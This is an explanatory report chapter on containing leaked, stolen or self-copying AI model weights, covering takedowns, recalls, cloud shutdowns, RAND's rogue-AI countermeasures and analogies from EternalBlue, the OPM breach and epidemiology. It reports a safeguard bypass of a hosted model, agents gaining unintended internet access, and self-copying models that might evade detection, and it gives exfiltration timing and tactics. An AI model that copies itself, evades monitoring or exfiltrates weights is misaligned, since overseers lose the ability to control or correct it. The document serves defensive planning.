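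### What responders can reset, revoke or patch

Someone can copy model weights without taking the original, just as they can copy passwords, signing keys, personal data and exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a software flaw. These secrets differ in how much responders can do to make the copy worthless.

| What leaked | What responders can do | What the copy is worth afterwards |
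|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Reset it and end any sessions the thief has opened | Nothing, unless the owner used the same password elsewhere |
| Leaked signing key | Revoke and replace it; check whatever it has signed since the leak | Nothing, wherever systems have stopped accepting the old key |
| Published personal data | Cancel card numbers, reissue documents, warn the people affected | Names, birth dates and medical histories keep their value |
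| Leaked exploit | Patch the software flaw | It still works on systems that nobody has patched |
| Model weights | Nothing, unless the file was encrypted and the key is safe | Its full value, until the holder has a better model |

A stolen password works only on systems that accept it, as does a stolen signing key, which is used to prove that software or credentials are genuine. An exploit works only on software that still has the flaw. In each case, someone other than the thief can change the system that the secret depends on. Copied weights contain the whole model and run on a computer the holder supplies, so the developer has no such system to change.

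Published personal data is the closest comparison to copied weights, but it may include card numbers that a bank can cancel, while a copied model has no part that can be cancelled. Defenders can still block some uses of the model. If someone uses it to find flaws in software, the software's makers can patch each flaw they learn about. Patching a system against a leaked exploit makes that exploit useless there, but someone with a copied model can keep looking for other flaws.

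### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a powerful hosted model, on 9 June 2026, withdrew it within days, then repaired its safeguards and brought it back. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order on 12 June required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

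The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, reporting that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Whether or not the order was justified, the company was able to comply with it.

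During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. However, it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

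Anthropic's response was close to the textbook one. It cut off access to contain the problem, fixed the weakness, had others test the repair and returned the model to service. It could do so because every user reached Fable 5 through systems that Anthropic could shut down. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the order came, and could have kept running them without the new classifier.

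The suspension could not take back the answers users had received in the first three days, and it would have had no effect on a stolen copy. A thief could have gained more than Fable 5's users had, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. It described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The stolen weights would not have included the classifiers that screened Fable 5's users. Anthropic also could not have filtered out the hacking knowledge without making the model much less useful to its partners.

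### The time it takes to copy a model

The last chance to contain a theft of weights comes while the file is still leaving the developer's network. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours.

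| Outgoing speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Someone has 2.2 hours to notice the traffic, recognise it as theft and cut the connection, possibly in the middle of the night. A thief who controls the machine can shorten that time by rounding the weights more coarsely before sending them. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the file size and the transfer time. Even an unfinished copy may be useful, because research on reconstructing hidden parts of split models suggests that a thief with most of a small model could rebuild the rest. Nobody knows how far that extends to large models.

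The developer can give responders more time by limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. The limit should be low enough that copying the model takes longer than detecting an intruder. To protect a one-terabyte file, a developer confident of noticing an intruder within a week has to keep outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights below about 13 megabits per second.

Detection may take longer than a week. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, 54 days passed between the agents' first unintended internet access and the alert that set off the full investigation. To prevent a complete one-terabyte file from leaving in that time, the limit on outbound data would have to be about 1.7 megabits per second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

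A machine that only answers questions in text can still send many answers under such a low limit. A thousand-word answer takes up roughly 6 kilobytes, so one terabyte holds more than 160 million of them. At 1.7 megabits per second, a machine could send about 35 such answers every second, before technical overheads. A large transfer would also stand out against traffic that small.

The limit is harder to apply across a whole company because a thief who controls a hundred machines can send a different part of the file from each, so the developer has to add up the traffic from all of them. Developers also have legitimate reasons to move weights quickly, for instance to a new data centre or a cloud partner. A thief would want those fast connections, so they need the strictest checks on who can use them and where the data goes. Limits on network traffic do not stop an employee from copying the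 file to a portable drive and walking out with it.

Once someone has finished downloading a published model, the developer can no longer recall every copy. The developer can still stop offering the file, which the UK AI Security Institute expects to slow its spread.

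## How far copies can be removed or disabled

A developer that cannot recall every copy of a model may still be able to get many of them removed, depending on where they are. A website can delete a model file it offers for download, and a cloud company can shut down a model running on machines it rents out. Neither can delete a copy on someone's own computer, but a government can order people to delete such copies or prosecute them for keeping one.

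Removing only some copies can still prevent harm if people would have misused those copies, or if new ones become harder to get. There is little experience of this with AI models, and most of it concerns websites.

### Taking a leaked model off public websites

In 2023 Meta tried to remove its LLaMA language models, which had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, from the public internet. *Runaway LLaMA* dates their release to 24 February, when Meta offered them to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people send pieces of a file directly between their computers. Because the copies are spread across those computers, no single company can delete them all.

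Users also put LLaMA on ordinary websites, including Hugging Face and GitHub, where programmers share code. Meta had more power there. On 20 March 2023, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). Other GitHub users had made linked copies of the project, and the company stated, after checking a sample, that all or most of them infringed Meta's rights to the same extent as the original. Since there were more than 100 copies, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

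The takedown probably could not have gone much better, since one letter covered 403 projects within about a day, but it came about 17 days after the leak. The largest LLaMA model, about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits a weight, takes under three hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

GitHub's action also had no effect on BitTorrent. CyberScoop had already reported that the model was easily available through a variety of torrents. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, cautioned users against uploading the weights there, but he could not control what people sent each other directly. In June two US senators wrote to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. The senators were criticising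 Meta and had not counted the copies in circulation, and nobody else seems to have done so either.

Meta could demand removal because it had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, but GitHub acted on Meta's claim without a court ruling. Copyright is less useful to a developer that regrets releasing a model under an open licence, because common open licences permanently allow anyone who keeps to the terms to copy and share the file.

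### Removing a model that users are free to share

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an AI model that generates images from written descriptions. RunwayML, an AI company, published it on Hugging Face under a licence that let people pass it on, and later removed it.

Stability AI, which also had a claim to the model, had earlier asked for a takedown. According to the Hugging Face discussion *Legal issue(s)*, the site marked the page as having disputed intellectual property rights while it waited for a formal legal request. It reserved the right to disable the page later and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

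RunwayML removed its page for the model stable-diffusion-v1-5. The page disappeared around August 2024, according to a notice by muhammad-mujtaba-ai, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, which told people to use another copy. Software that fetched the model from the old address stopped working. When aki0327 asked for access to the missing page in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, another user gave the address of a copy with the same content.

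That copy had been on Hugging Face since at least early September 2024. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed the figure 3.77 million beside it in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The figures are unlabelled but are probably downloads over the previous month. The 37% drop may have more to do with the model's age than with its removal. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive copy still online in July 2026, describes the model as several generations out of date. Another copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August 2026.

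The model was still available on the same website two years after its publisher removed it. But this was a weak test of what a takedown can do, because the licence allowed the new uploads and nobody seems to have tried to stop them.

A host could block exact copies of a model by recording each file's checksum and refusing uploads that match. Rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model slightly would change the checksum, so to catch altered copies the host would also need the less certain forensic tools described earlier. Neither method would affect copies on other sites.

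### Shutting down copies on rented machines

A person who has a large model still needs powerful machines to run it, and often rents them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, propose using this dependence. Most of the paper covers the restrictions a developer can place on a hosted model when a danger appears after release. They write that such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models, so their framework excludes those models.

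In an appendix they consider what cloud companies could do about models that someone has published, leaked or stolen. Most large-scale use of AI models takes place on these companies' machines. It needs a great deal of computing power and memory, and cloud data centres usually provide it most cheaply. A cloud company could therefore help to detect a harmful use, identify the customer responsible and switch the model off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways to make this possible:

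- Cloud companies report how much AI computing each customer uses, which they already know because they bill for it.
- They check the identity of customers who rent a lot of it. The example given is a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months.
- Police and governments have a direct line to the companies and the power to stop misuse.
- Customers register or license a model before running it on a large scale, although O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be hard to verify.
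- After an incident, investigators trace the harm back to a model and to whoever rented the machines.

They cite websites that sell illegal drugs as a precedent. The people who run these sites are often anonymous, and the authorities respond by shutting down the servers. They give no example of a cloud company shutting down a copied AI model.

How much this would achieve depends on how many chips a holder needs. The calculation of copying times used a model with one trillion weights, which also serves as the example here. Developers have published models of this size, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in 2025. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and cost about $32,000 in early 2025, based on the price given earlier for eight. Dividing the file size by 141 gigabytes and rounding up gives the smallest number of H200s that can hold the weights.

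| Bits per weight | File size | H200s needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 15 | $480,000 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 8 | $256,000 |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 4 | $128,000 |

These figures leave out long inputs, servers and electricity. At 8 bits, a single server with eight chips is enough to run the model, far below the 1,000 chips in the example of an identity check. A check set at 1,000 chips would catch a company offering a copied model to the public but miss a small group using the model for its own purposes. Lowering the limit to eight chips would cover a great many ordinary customers, such as university laboratories and new companies.

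Identity checks also do not show a cloud company which model a customer is running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest marking a model's output with watermarks or signatures to help investigators trace it, but someone who holds a copy of the model can usually run it without adding these marks. A cloud company is more likely to learn about misuse from a victim or the police.

If a cloud company shuts down the machines a customer is using to misuse a model, a customer who kept another copy can upload it to another company's machines, within minutes on a fast connection. The new company may be in a country where the authorities will not help. In that case, the shutdown interrupts the misuse without removing the model.

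None of this affects holders who own their machines. O'Brien and colleagues mention them only in a footnote, where they accept that running a model in one's own large data centre may be cheaper than renting. A small holder does not need a data centre. A server with eight H200 GPUs draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens, so its power use would not attract attention. A holder who can accept slower answers can also keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper.

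Owning enough machines to run a model on a very large scale is expensive. A thousand servers with eight H200s each would cost about $256 million, and few criminal groups could buy or hide that much equipment. Most would have to rent or steal access, and cloud companies could then notice them. Shutdowns by cloud companies should therefore work best against harms that depend on volume, such as automated fraud against millions of people. They are much less effective where a few good answers would be enough, as in designing a biological weapon.

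*Deployment corrections* describes a scenario in which nobody tries to remove a leaked model. The weights of one company's most powerful model leak, and people use them to write prompts that defeat the filters on another company's more capable hosted model. The second company withdraws its model, obtains the leaked one, uses it to train better detection systems and then restores its service.

### What a recall order can reach

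The easiest outside copies to remove are those held by organizations that have signed contracts with the developer, because the developer knows who has them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner with access to the weights to comply with a decision to restrict or shut down the model. A cloud partner that breaks such a contract can lose business or face a lawsuit.

Governments can also put pressure on developers. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but a provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

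The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are the products people build from models. Article 93 uses the same words for the models themselves. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from becoming available to more users. For published weights, the developer could delete its own download page and ask other sites to delete theirs. Recalling a system means trying to get it back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. This is harder with weights, because a holder can return a file and still keep a copy, and the developer can disable a copy only if it built in a way to do so before release.

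A recall of published weights would probably be a request to delete them. If the developer had required registration, it could write to everyone who registered, and it could announce the recall to everyone else. The Act defines recall by the aim of a measure, so a developer might comply by making a serious effort even if most copies survived. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only two months, so it is not yet clear how it would interpret "recall" in such a case.

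A recall could work reasonably well with companies that sell products or services in the EU, because they answer to customers and regulators and can usually switch to another model. Private individuals and people outside the EU have less reason to comply. Recalls of faulty kettles succeed because the owner is usually the person in danger, but someone who plans to harm others with a model doesn't have that reason to give it up.

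Developers can do more before they release a model than after. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

Article 93 is even less useful after a theft, because it applies only to the developer. Restricting the hosted version might leave the thief with one of the few working copies.

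### Making possession a crime

A criminal ban applies directly to whoever holds a copy. In February 2025 the UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The bill was before the House of Lords at the end of 2025.

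Under such a law, police who find the model on a suspect's computer would not have to prove that the suspect had used it to make images. Websites would have a strong reason to remove these models, and some people would be afraid to download them. But the police would still need grounds to search a computer, and the file would be easy to hide or encrypt.

This kind of ban suits models with one criminal purpose, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own one. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, because thousands of companies and researchers may be using it for ordinary work. A ban would have to give them time to delete it or exempt them. People planning serious crimes with the model already risk long sentences, so a further offence may not deter them much. A ban could still help by making the model harder to find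 and giving police a way to act before an attack.

### What requests to delete would achieve

Recalls and bans both depend largely on people deleting their copies when told to. Suppose that 100,000 people have downloaded a model, 20 of whom intend to harm others with it, and the developer finds that the model is dangerous and asks everyone to delete it. If 95% of the other 99,980 people comply and none of the 20 do, 94,981 copies are deleted and 5,019 remain, including all 20 held by people who intend harm.

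That is an extraordinary response to a request of this kind, and it removes almost 95% of the copies. It does not stop any of the 20. The result is the same with more or less cooperation from the others:

| Well-meaning holders who delete | Copies left | Copies held by people intending harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 20 |
| 50% | 50,010 | 20 |
| 95% | 5,019 | 20 |
| 99% | 1,020 | 20 |
| All | 20 | 20 |

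These numbers are invented, and real holders do not divide so neatly. A frightening enough recall might persuade a few of the 20. But the people whose copies matter most are likely to be the least willing to delete a dangerous model, so the percentage of copies removed is a poor measure of how much safer the public is.

Deletion by well-meaning holders does help in one way, because it leaves fewer copies that could leak through a careless employee, a stolen laptop or a break-in. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of reaching someone who means harm, 99,980 copies would add about ten dangerous holders a year, while 4,999 would add about one every two years. The benefit of deletion largely disappears if the same file is still on public websites, because anyone can download it there.

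Takedowns can also reduce the number of new holders. Suppose that, without a takedown, another 400,000 people would download the model over the following year, and that the same proportion, 1 in 5,000, intend harm. That makes 80 more dangerous holders. If the main websites remove the model, most people who were only curious will give up. Those who intend harm will probably look harder, but even if half of them find a copy elsewhere, the takedown keeps the model from the other 40, which is twice the number of dangerous holders when the developer raised the alarm.

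A takedown helps most when it comes early and other sites cooperate. It helps less as mirrors appear, as they did for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its benefit also depends on what else is available, since people who cannot find one model may turn to an equivalent from another developer.

### A model that copies itself

The hardest case is a model that copies itself from machine to machine, as agents did in the laboratory tests described earlier. O'Brien and colleagues compare such a model to a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and think the original developer would probably have no control over the copies.

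In one respect this would be easier to deal with than a theft, because the owners of the affected machines would want the copies gone and could help find and delete them. If the model were as large as the one in the table above, only machines with a lot of memory could run it well, and many of those are in data centres with professional staff. But the model might try to avoid detection, move before anyone shut it down, or make smaller versions of itself that ran on ordinary computers.

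If those efforts failed, governments would have only drastic measures left. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines three. Vermeer assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considers only technical measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be better wherever the targets are known.

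A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronic equipment. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out so the atmosphere could recover.

Even then, many computers might survive. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse's field to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to power lines. The AI needs these, but so do hospitals, water systems and the people trying to stop it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using such a pulse may not be a viable option.

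**Shutting down the internet.** Without the internet, copies of the AI would find it harder to spread and coordinate. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt a shutdown. The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing routes for data. The 12 organisations that operate the top level of the domain name system, which translates names such as website addresses into the numbers computers use, could switch it off. Or people could physically disconnect the largest exchange points and undersea cables.

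The first method would need nearly all the main network operators to act together, and most of them are probably outside the United States. The second looks more practical, since nine of the 12 organisations are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep their own records of addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The third is harder to carry out fully because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it all.

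A long shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, industry and the armed forces. In NIST's terms it would be containment, since every existing copy would remain afterwards. Vermeer points out that people would have to organise the eradication without the internet.

One kind of AI program would spread across computers and use up the processing power a rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Hunter/killer AI comes closest to eradication of all the measures he examines, and it could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

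It would also have to break into machines all over the world and defeat an opponent that adapts. A program independent enough to do that might itself escape control, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it too weak to win. Vermeer considers AI programs more likely to work than the other measures, but calls them highly speculative. A built-in off switch would let people remove the first kind of program after the crisis, but the AI might find the switch and use it.

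He suggests combining the measures, for example by using AI programs first and then shutting down the internet to prevent a second spread, but thinks even a combination might fail. He mainly recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing in advance with other countries and companies on what each would do. With that preparation, many local shutdowns could replace a single drastic act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures.

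None of the three measures would reliably destroy a copy on an unplugged drive. Hunter/killer AI could not reach it, an internet shutdown would not affect it, and an electromagnetic pulse might well leave it intact. Anyone who later connected the drive to a suitable computer could start the model again.

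## Earlier cases of response without recovery

No available measure reaches a copy of a model on an unplugged drive, so responders to a leak have to plan for copies that survive. Software makers have faced the same problem with attack tools that anyone could download, the US government with stolen files on its own staff, and health authorities with a virus they could not eradicate. Because responders could not recover or eliminate the tools, files or virus, they mostly worked to protect what these could damage.

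### EternalBlue and unpatched machines

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in SMBv1, an old version of the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. An attacker who sends specially crafted messages to a vulnerable machine can run programs on it. Security researchers generally attribute the exploit to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which kept it secret.

Microsoft fixed the flaw a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

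| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 16 March | US-CERT, a government security team, urges people to install it | 2 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) gives the date of the patch, and two CISA alerts, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017) and *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), give the next two dates.

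The leak caused little alarm among specialists. Microsoft reported in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that "most of the exploits are already patched". Trend Micro, a security company, notes that Microsoft's engineers could not make the remaining three work on supported versions of Windows. *ETERNALBLUE* (Ullrich, 2017) explained that the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, kept its public alert level at green because a patch was available. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that Microsoft had already dealt with the danger, except on unsupported versions.

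Four weeks after the leak, someone combined EternalBlue with ransomware that spread by itself between computers. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the resulting WannaCry attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. WannaCry could spread only to unpatched computers, so at least roughly that many were still exposed 59 days after the fix came out.

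The UK's public spending auditors studied WannaCry's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 603 other organisations, 595 of them GP practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number exceeded 19,000. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

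Every infected NHS organisation had Windows machines that were either unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a free patch had been available since March. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. But it had no power to make them do so, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had assessed cyber security on site at 88 trusts, and none passed.

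NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but its main effect was to destroy data. It first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then used EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines. Those passwords let it move from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

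### What protected people from the leaked exploit

Nobody could recall EternalBlue, but defenders could fix the machines it worked on. The most useful step was a private warning before the leak to Microsoft, the one company that could write the patch. The warning gave every customer a month to install the patch before criminals had the exploit. Microsoft's acknowledgements did not name whoever had reported the flaw. SiliconANGLE calls this uncommon and a possible sign that the NSA itself had warned the company, but Microsoft denied that it had.

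After the leak, defenders could still reduce the damage in several ways:

- NHS organisations that had not installed the patch could have protected themselves by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet, according to the National Audit Office.
- Microsoft released patches for some versions of Windows it no longer supported, such as Windows XP, but only after WannaCry had struck.
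- A security researcher activated a "kill-switch" on the evening of 12 May. The malicious program checked for a particular web address before locking a machine, and once the address was working, it stopped locking new ones.

The kill-switch probably spared many organisations. NHS Digital and NHS England later found another 92 organisations whose systems were contacting its web address, although some may have been doing so as part of their own security work. But the kill-switch existed only because WannaCry's makers had written it into their program. It did not affect EternalBlue itself, and NotPetya had no such address for a researcher to activate.

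The EternalBlue case supports warning defenders early, but it suggests that a warning does much less good if nobody can make them act on it. A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws could use it to find them first and report them to the software's makers. The makers could issue patches, as Microsoft did, but customers would still have to install them. Microsoft could write the fix for every machine vulnerable to EternalBlue, whereas a copied model can be used for fraud, hacking or biological research, and no single company can fix everything it might be used against.

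### The stolen personnel files

In April 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs human resources for the federal government, discovered a theft of personnel data on current and former employees. In early June, while investigating, it found that records from background checks for government work had also been stolen. The records contained the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *OPM Data Breach* breaks this total down into 19.7 million people who had applied for a check and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or partners.

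The records held some information about applicants' mental health and finances, and some included fingerprints and notes from investigators' interviews. The thieves also took usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in their forms, according to OPM's announcement, republished in the 446th Airlift Wing's *OPM announces steps to protect workers from cyber threats*.

OPM first estimated that the thieves had the fingerprints of 1.1 million people. In September, OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million, about a quarter of everyone affected, because officials had found archived records they had not previously analysed. They could correct the number because they still had the originals. Similarly, a developer whose model is stolen can test its own copy to learn what the thief's copy can do.

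The loss was Not Recoverable under NIST's 2012 categories, and OPM's measures did not include an attempt to get the records back. OPM offered free identity theft and fraud protection to everyone affected and to their dependent children under 18, and began mailing notification letters. Experts from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies formed a working group to consider how an adversary might misuse the fingerprints, then and in future, and to look for ways to prevent it. OPM said federal experts believed the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited at the time but could change as technology developed. It promised to give the people affected more information if new methods of misuse appeared.

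These remedies suited some of the stolen data better than the rest. Victims could change stolen passwords, and fraud protection might catch a thief opening a bank account with a stolen Social Security number. Neither helps much against a foreign intelligence service, which could use the interview notes to decide whom to recruit or blackmail. The fingerprints could also expose a government employee who later travelled under a false name, if another country's border officials had the stolen set for comparison. It is hard to judge how much harm the response prevented, because successful espionage might leave no sign that the victims or OPM could see.

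The working group is the part of OPM's response most worth copying after a theft of weights. Tests of a stolen model can go out of date too, and a group that repeated them could warn people when the results changed.

Warning the right people would be harder, though, because a model's weights, unlike OPM's files, do not name anyone. The fingerprints also have fewer uses than weights, since someone can only use them to identify a person or fool a scanner. An agency worried about forged prints can ask for a second proof of identity at the door.

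### Control, elimination and eradication

Epidemiologists have more precise terms than computer security specialists for the aims of a response that may never remove the cause of the problem. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) reports the definitions discussed at a 1997 workshop on eradicating infectious diseases.

| Aim | Meaning | Are continued measures necessary? | Example |
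|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborn babies |
| Elimination of infections | No infections with a particular agent in a defined area | Yes, to prevent its return | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere in the world, permanently | No | Smallpox |
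| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | No | None |

In this vocabulary, what NIST calls eradication is closer to the elimination of infections, because responders clear one organisation's network and then keep monitoring it in case the attacker comes back. Eradicating a leaked model in Dowdle's sense would mean that no copy existed outside the developer and nobody needed to keep searching for new ones. The developer could still keep the original, much as two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the smallpox virus.

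The workshop identified three main signs that people could eradicate a disease. They need an effective way to interrupt its transmission and practical tests sensitive enough to detect infections that could spread. The agent must also depend on humans, meaning it has no other vertebrate host and does not multiply in the environment.

Smallpox met all three conditions. A vaccine protected people from infection, and the distinctive rash let health workers recognise cases without a laboratory. The virus had no animal host, so it could not survive once people stopped passing it on. Vaccinators could therefore look for cases and vaccinate the people around them until no cases remained. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

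Few other diseases can be eradicated. Dowdle notes that an international task force evaluated more than 80 candidates in 1993 and judged only six eradicable. Earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws had failed. Yellow fever also infects monkeys, so vaccinating people cannot eradicate it. Dowdle warns that a failed campaign damages credibility as well as wasting money, and that even a promising one can draw resources from equally important health problems that cannot be eradicated.

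Copied weights look hard to eradicate by all three signs. Takedowns only slow their spread, there is no test for a copy on a private computer, and a copy could survive on an unplugged drive and spread again later, as a disease can from an animal host.

Dowdle cautions that a disease nobody can eradicate today may become eradicable when research produces better tools. Future models could likewise become eradicable if encryption or hardware locking becomes practical. For weights already circulating in many countries, control is the only aim on the list that fits. Somebody has to decide what level of harm is acceptable and pay for the measures indefinitely.

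### New Zealand gives up elimination

In 2021 New Zealand changed its aim in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the government, researchers and two phases of a public inquiry have documented in detail how it went. Its original pandemic plan, written for influenza, had aimed at mitigation, or reducing the harm while a disease spreads. In late March 2020, about a month after its first case, the country had switched to elimination. It closed the border to most travellers, quarantined those who came in, traced the contacts of each case and used lockdowns. By May it had eliminated the first wave.

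In *The next phase in Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 response*, Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2021) credit New Zealand's strategy with the lowest COVID-19 death rate in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The strategy was also relatively good for the economy, and for much of the pandemic people had more personal freedom than in many other places.

The more infectious Delta variant appeared in Auckland on 17 August 2021, and the methods that had ended earlier outbreaks did not end this one. On 4 October the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, told the country that a return to zero cases was "incredibly difficult" and that long periods of heavy restrictions had not achieved it. In the speech, published as *Auckland Roadmap*, she argued that elimination had mattered because there had been no vaccines. The share of Aucklanders who were fully vaccinated rose from 25% when the outbreak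 began to 52% seven weeks later.

Ardern set out three steps for easing Auckland's lockdown. In the first, from the end of the next day, up to ten people from two households could meet outdoors. Shops would reopen in the second step and restaurants in the third. She gave no dates for the last two steps. Ministers would consider the effects of each change and how many people had been vaccinated before moving on.

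The new aim was less clear than the steps. Baker and colleagues wrote that the government had not formally announced or defined it, and judged from the measures that it was suppression, which meant keeping case numbers low without trying to reach zero. Dyer's *Is New Zealand's switch in policy a step forward or a retreat?* described it as a move to mitigation. People who had spent seven weeks in lockdown could reasonably ask which of these two goals they were working towards.

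The Royal Commission that investigated the response explained part of the confusion in its first report. According to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024), the commissioners heard that decision-makers had been reluctant to announce the end of elimination because they expected a public reaction to the virus becoming established. Officials had also not prepared an alternative. They had time to plan for new variants and an exit from the strategy between June 2020 and August 2021, when the virus was not spreading in the community, but they were busy with the immediate response. Chris Hipkins, who had been the minister responsible, agreed that planning further ahead was something "we didn't nail".

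*Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, accepts that elimination was no longer feasible but criticises the government for adapting too late to the later variants. The commission called the transition "far from smooth" (quoted in RNZ, *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated*, 2026). The commissioners thought officials should have started work on a suppression strategy much earlier in 2021, with options for an outbreak they could not contain. They recommended that governments present any future elimination strategy as temporary from the start.

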